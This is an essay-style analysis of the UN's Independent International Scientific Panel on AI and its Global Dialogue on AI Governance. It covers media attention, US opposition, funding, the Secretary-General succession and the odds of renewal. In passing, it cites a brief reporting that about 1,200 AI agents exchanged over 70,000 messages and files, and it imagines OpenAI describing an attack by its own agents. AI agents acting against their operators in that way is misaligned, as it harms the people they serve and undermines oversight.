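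The UN report and the Safety Report can each make the other seem less new. An editor who ran a story in February about Bengio warning of AI's dangers may not want a similar one in late April. In 2026 the reports came out five months apart. If the next Safety Report also appears in February, the gap in 2027 will be less than three months, followed by more than nine months without a full report from either group. An autumn update to the Safety Report would fill part of the longer gap.

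The summits that began at Bletchley moved to Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Only the first had "safety" in its name. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit", and the agenda broadened too. According to the Hindustan Times preview, Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised at New Delhi that the Global South would shape and build AI as well as use it. A summit series can therefore continue while focusing less on the danger that prompted it, and the same could happen to the Dialogue.

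These summits haven't clashed with the Dialogue's dates so far, and they can give the Panel publicity. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026) summarises a session on 20 February, during the week of the New Delhi summit, where Guterres announced that the Panel's 40 members had been confirmed and argued that AI governance needs facts rather than hype. The Panel had no report to present until four and a half months later.

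China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai has usually taken place in July in recent years. It competes more directly with the Dialogue when the Dialogue is held in Geneva, because both fall in the same month and technology reporters may not have the budget for two long trips. The overlap should end in 2027, when the Dialogue moves to New York in May.

| Event | Usual timing | Share devoted to AI risk | Likely effect on attention to the UN's dates |
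|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Around February, with later updates | Most of it | Helps with content, competes for novelty |
| Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi | Irregular; February in 2025 and 2026 | Shrinking | Helps slightly |
| World Artificial Intelligence Conference | July | Small | Competes in Geneva years |
| AI for Good | July | Small | Brings reporters, but shares them |
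| Security Council briefings | No fixed date | High in September 2026 | Helps when a Co-Chair speaks |

The ratings in the last column are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects. Events held in the same week can also increase the attention each one gets. IISD opened its joint article on the three Geneva meetings with the Panel's warning about safeguards, even though the other two meetings were mostly about the benefits of technology. Readers interested in digital development therefore came across a warning they might otherwise have missed.

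In its July report, the Panel called the existing summits and conferences "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggested a UN platform as one way to make the discussion continuous. The Panel is part of the UN's arrangement, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its description seems fair. Each host of the summit series can change the theme, while the resolution at least gives the Dialogue a permanent list of subjects, starting with safe AI.

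A reader who learns about loss of control from the Safety Report or Amodei's essay is just as well informed as one who learns about it from the Panel, even though the UN gets no credit. Other events therefore matter most as rivals if the aim is to draw attention to the Panel itself rather than to AI risk. In a year as busy as 2026, the UN's calendar probably adds little to the total attention AI risk receives. It would add more in a quiet year, when companies and governments have moved on to other things, but the summer of 2026 can't show whether the Panel would still get coverage then.

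### When an incident helps

An incident can also make a scheduled event newsworthy if the two are related. News of a royal birth kept the IPBES assessment off British front pages because the stories were unrelated. An AI accident in the week of a Dialogue would also take over the front pages, but reporters would then ask the delegates and the Panel about it.

The UN can't rely on the timing. Suppose that four AI incidents a year are serious enough to lead the general news, and that they happen at random. The chance that at least one falls in the four weeks before a given Dialogue is

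1 − e^(−4 × 4/52) ≈ 26%

The figure of four such incidents a year is invented, but even with eight the chance would be only about 46%. The Panel can improve its chances of getting attention by publishing briefs after incidents instead of hoping that incidents will precede the Dialogue.

The September brief suggests that the Panel could become a source reporters turn to after an incident. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* credited the Panel with finding that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although METR had published those numbers in August. The Panel got the credit because it had collected the evidence in one place, and the UN's name probably made it sound more official.

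The same article shows how the UN can get around the ban on recommendations. The Panel provided the findings, and Guterres backed them and called for a new international body to set AI standards. This gave the reporter both a warning and a demand, which worked better than the question session at the July launch, where the Co-Chairs had no demand to offer.

The Panel has one clear advantage over other sources after an incident: it doesn't develop or sell AI. OpenAI's account of an attack by its own agents will raise doubts, however honest it is. But reporters will examine the Panel's independence too. On 25 September, four days after the brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. If other newsrooms take up that accusation, they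 may turn to other sources after the next incident.

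## Will the Panel and the Dialogue survive US opposition, thin funding and the 2027 review?

The Panel will need to publish reports for several years before journalists turn to it out of habit, but the General Assembly can reconsider both the Panel and the Dialogue as early as September 2027. Both will probably continue, because most governments support them and the United States has no veto over the decision. But they may have little money for publicity and an agenda with less on AI risk.

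### What the renewal clause says

In the last paragraph of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly decided that the continuation of the two bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during the review of the Global Digital Compact. This allows a decision but doesn't require one. The paragraph also sets no end date for either body, so it doesn't close them automatically if nobody acts.

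It is therefore unclear what happens if the General Assembly decides nothing. On a plain reading of the resolution, the Dialogue continues, because it is convened "annually" and the 2026 and 2027 host conferences are only where it will "initially" take place. People who follow the process read the mandate more narrowly. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 discussion gave the Panel three years but thought the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The Center on International Cooperation also discusses what the Dialogue might become "beyond its current mandate".

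The wording favours the first reading, but a third Dialogue would still need a host conference, two Co-Chairs and UN staff to organise it. The resolution names no host for 2028 and only "invites" the President of the General Assembly to appoint Co-Chairs. A government that wanted to stop the Dialogue could argue that the mandate had run out, and officials short of money might welcome that argument.

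The Panel is safer than the Dialogue because its members' terms last until 11 February 2029, so they can still write the 2027 and 2028 reports even if the review ends without a decision. After that, somebody has to choose a new Panel, but the resolution asks the Secretary-General for only one open call and one list of 40 names, and doesn't describe a second round.

| Decision at the review | Third Dialogue in 2028 | Panel's 2028 report | New Panel in 2029 |
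|---|---|---|---|
| Renew both unchanged | Very likely | Very likely | Likely, after another open call |
| Change their terms | Likely, perhaps in another form | Very likely | Likely, perhaps under other rules |
| Decide nothing | Uncertain | Likely | Uncertain |
| End the Dialogue only | No | Likely, but with no Dialogue to present it at | Uncertain |

Changes to the terms could increase or reduce public attention. A fixed release date for the report would help newsrooms plan, while a Dialogue every two years would halve the number of meetings. Governments could also ask for the right to approve the report, as they already do with the IPCC's summaries, and this would slow the Panel down.

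The General Assembly could also postpone the decision, since its eighty-second session lasts until September 2028, but that would leave little time to prepare for a Dialogue that year. The first pair of Co-Chairs had 248 days before their meeting. To give a third pair as long before a Dialogue in early July 2028, the President would have to appoint them around the start of November 2027, only weeks after the review.

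### What the United States objects to

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote on 26 August 2025, although it was willing to oppose a resolution alone that day. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

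Its opposition became public four weeks later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI or put it under central control, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Dialogue's launch meeting took place the next day without the United States. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Kratsios called existential risk (the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) an "ideological fixation".

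The most direct attack on the Panel came on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the members. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the US representative requested a vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to its "core missions", such as peace and human rights, instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

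This objection is partly misdirected because the Panel can't regulate anything and isn't supposed to recommend rules. A US official could reply that scientific reports often prepare the way for rules, as the IPCC's did for the climate treaties.

The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. Ukraine objected to one expert, nominated by Russia, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. A similar vote would easily be enough for the renewal, even if it needed the two-thirds majority that the UN Charter requires for the budget and other important questions, since 98% of the votes for or against were in favour.

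Eight days after the vote, Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the same speech, he recalled that Vice President Vance had used the previous summit, in Paris, to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

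Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, left more room for cooperation in June. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that he was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not yet decided how to do so. The Panel's first report covers two of these topics, cybersecurity and deepfakes.

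The US tone was milder in Geneva too, at least in an attendee's notes. Richardson (2026), in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, reports that the US speaker, Katy Strickland, praised AI as a new industry with large benefits. She wanted governments to treat companies as full partners and argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do. The notes record no attack on the Panel or the Dialogue. Ten months after skipping the launch, the United States sent a speaker, but it still opposed global governance.

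### Does US opposition help or hurt coverage?

Without the US, the Dialogue lacks some of the people reporters most want to quote. Editors may also skip the meeting because they doubt that the UN can achieve much on AI without the country that leads the technology. CSIS concluded that US rejection "substantially reduces" the Dialogue's relevance in the near term, although it still valued the wide participation of other countries.

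American companies have engaged with the UN on AI despite their government's opposition. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch that the United States skipped, and Microsoft and Google sent senior executives to Geneva. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic later briefed the Security Council, where the United States is a permanent member. Executives may care more about how senior a meeting is than about Washington's opinion of the UN.

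Open opposition can also create news. The appointment of 40 scientists would normally interest few editors, but the US request for a vote turned it into a dispute. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) opened with the overwhelming vote and the strong US objection. AFP's story from New Delhi had Kratsios's rejection of global governance as its headline.

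These stories made the UN's work on AI more visible, but they were mainly about who should control the technology. A dispute about existential risk would draw more attention to AI risk itself. If a senior US official dismissed the Panel's next report as an "ideological fixation", reporters could ask Bengio for a reply, and the argument might bring the Panel's findings to people who would never read a story about a UN report. But many Americans might judge the findings by what they think of the president, as has happened with climate change.

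The Dialogue would probably get the least coverage if a minor US official gave an uncontroversial speech, because reporters would have neither a famous speaker nor a dispute to write about. This is close to what happened in Geneva. The United States could easily do the same in New York, where it has a large UN mission and wouldn't need to send anyone from Washington.

### The governments that want the UN to continue

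China supports a central role for the UN. In Geneva, its ambassador, Jia Guide, called on governments to keep the UN as the main channel and concentrate on capacity-building (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). He also said that countries have a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, a remark probably aimed at US pressure over Chinese technology.

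CSIS sees this support as partly strategic, because China can use UN bodies to weaken US leadership in AI and gain influence. China is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, but few signed at a high level and none were Western. If the organisation grows, China may have less reason to put effort into the Dialogue.

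Developing countries are the largest group of supporters. The Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the list of Panel members and stressed that selection should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit. Uruguay, speaking for the group, regretted that a vote had become necessary. India was more guarded. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Parvathaneni (2026) wanted the Panel's work to remain "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States".

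The Panel's supporters disagree about how independent it should be from governments. CSIS found that many Western governments prefer an independent, expert-led process, while many developing countries stress governments' right to shape the Panel. In February, the European Union and the UK emphasised independence, and the UK also asked the Panel to publish its working procedures. In 2027, this disagreement could become a dispute over who chooses the next members or whether governments may comment on drafts.

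A dispute over what the Panel should cover is even more relevant to AI risk. China told the General Assembly in February that the Panel should treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and governments also ranked it first in the consultation before Geneva. The votes to continue the Panel and the Dialogue will therefore come largely from countries that want them to focus more on development. Renewal might easily come with an instruction to the Panel to write more about access and skills. The Panel could still report on loss of control as much as before, but those reports would be a smaller share of its work.

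So far, governments have supported the UN process while also working with the United States. In late June 2026, Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva meeting less than two weeks after joining Pax Silica. US opposition would be more dangerous to the UN process if Washington made countries choose.

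### Who pays for it?

The resolution gives the Panel and the Dialogue no budget of their own. It asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates", which means with money and staff the UN already has. It also encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily, including by paying for people from developing countries to travel. These contributions have to be made publicly.

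Much of the support comes from borrowed staff, such as the UN staff who helped with the preliminary report. Spain also offered to host the Panel's first meeting in person. This keeps costs down, but an organisation that loses staff may recall those it has lent.

The UN is short of cash because some governments pay their contributions late or only in part, and its regular budget for 2026 cut more than 2,000 posts. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of that budget, more than any other country. According to Nextgov, President Trump has directed officials to leave several international bodies and cut funding for others. According to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*, the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, complained in November 2026 that the UN's budget had tripled and asked whether peace had tripled too.

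Unpaid bills could therefore hurt the Panel and the Dialogue more than a US vote against them. The UN has one way to press countries that don't pay, which is to suspend a government's vote in the General Assembly once it owes two full years of contributions. Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to get below that limit when the Assembly appointed the Panel. But the threat may not worry Washington much, since it would probably be outvoted on the Panel and the Dialogue anyway.

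The IPCC shows that a scientific body can survive on little money.

| | Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | A trust fund with voluntary contributions, mostly from governments |
| Staff | People lent by other UN bodies | A small permanent secretariat in Geneva, plus support units that host governments help to fund |

The IPCC's trust fund typically spends only several million Swiss francs a year, because scientists write the reports unpaid and host governments pay for part of the support. When the first Trump administration stopped contributing in 2017, other governments gave more, and the IPCC completed its next assessment. The Panel could probably survive the loss of one donor in the same way. If a yearly report cost as much as the IPBES Global Assessment, roughly US$2.5 million, ten governments could pay for it with US$250,000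 each.

In September 2026, the Panel was accused of having ties to donors who had financed AI companies. That accusation would be more damaging if such donors replaced government money. The United Kingdom called trust in the Panel's independence essential to its legitimacy, and a reporter who doubts that independence can quote another expert instead. Small contributions from governments in several regions would be safer than one large gift from a foundation or company.

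Funding shortages will probably reduce the Panel's publicity before they force it to close. The UN can cut spending on translations, press officers and travel and still meet every requirement of the resolution. The resolution doesn't require the UN to help reporters understand the Panel's report, or to run a campaign like the one that publicized the finding that a million species are threatened with extinction.

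### A new Secretary-General

António Guterres has promoted both bodies more prominently than any other UN official. He called the appointment of the Panel's members "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", introduced the first report and gave the speech in Geneva that most of the press remembered. Unlike the Panel's Co-Chairs, he could also tell governments what to do. His term ends on 31 December 2026.

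At the start of December, the Security Council had not agreed on the next secretary-general. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led an informal vote on 30 November with 11 votes in favour. A candidate needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, but two of them opposed her. They had also opposed her ten days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour, and only one permanent member opposed her, according to Wagenheim's *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (2026).

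The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council can't agree in time. Waltz has raised the possibility of "caretaker or interim options", but Patrika's *UN को नहीं मिल रहा नया बॉस!* reports that Guterres has refused to stay on temporarily after 1 January. A late compromise is still quite possible. In 1996, the Council chose Kofi Annan on 13 December, with 18 days left.

An interim Secretary-General would probably avoid new initiatives, and even a permanent one would have only about four months before the Dialogue in New York. During those months, the Panel has to finish its report and the Co-Chairs have to seek common understandings among governments. The new Secretary-General will also have to deal with wars and a shortage of money, and so may give AI less personal attention than Guterres did.

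The successor has not been chosen, so their position on AI is uncertain. If chosen, Grynspan might emphasise access more than loss of control, since the UN trade and development body she leads devoted its 2025 technology report to AI and development. Her country helped create the Panel and the Dialogue, but that is weak evidence of her own priorities.

The United States can't block a General Assembly resolution to renew the Panel and the Dialogue, but it can veto any candidate for Secretary-General. Guterres's successor may therefore be less willing than he was to criticise US policy on AI. The veto could also affect the Panel's membership, since under the current rules the next Secretary-General would recommend the 40 people who take over in 2029.

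### How likely is a third Dialogue?

The nearest precedent is encouraging. In December 2025, the General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) and agreed by consensus that the yearly WSIS Forum in Geneva should remain the main place for that work. It did so with the Trump administration in office and the UN short of money. But the forum was well established, while the Dialogue will have met only twice before its review.

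Suppose there is a 50% chance that the General Assembly renews both bodies more or less unchanged, a 15% chance that it changes them substantially, a 30% chance that it reaches no decision by the end of 2027 and a 5% chance that it ends the Dialogue. If the chance of a meeting in 2028 is then 95%, 80%, 60% and zero respectively, the overall chance is

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 78%

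These figures are guesses. The 60% estimate matters most, because it depends on whether officials organise a Dialogue that no government has explicitly renewed. The Panel's 2028 report is more likely, at perhaps 90%, because its members will still be in office.

If the drafts for the review name a host conference for 2028, that will be an early sign that the Dialogue will continue, and newsrooms can start planning for a third one before the General Assembly votes. If the drafts still don't name a host conference in September 2027, the 78% estimate will probably be too high.
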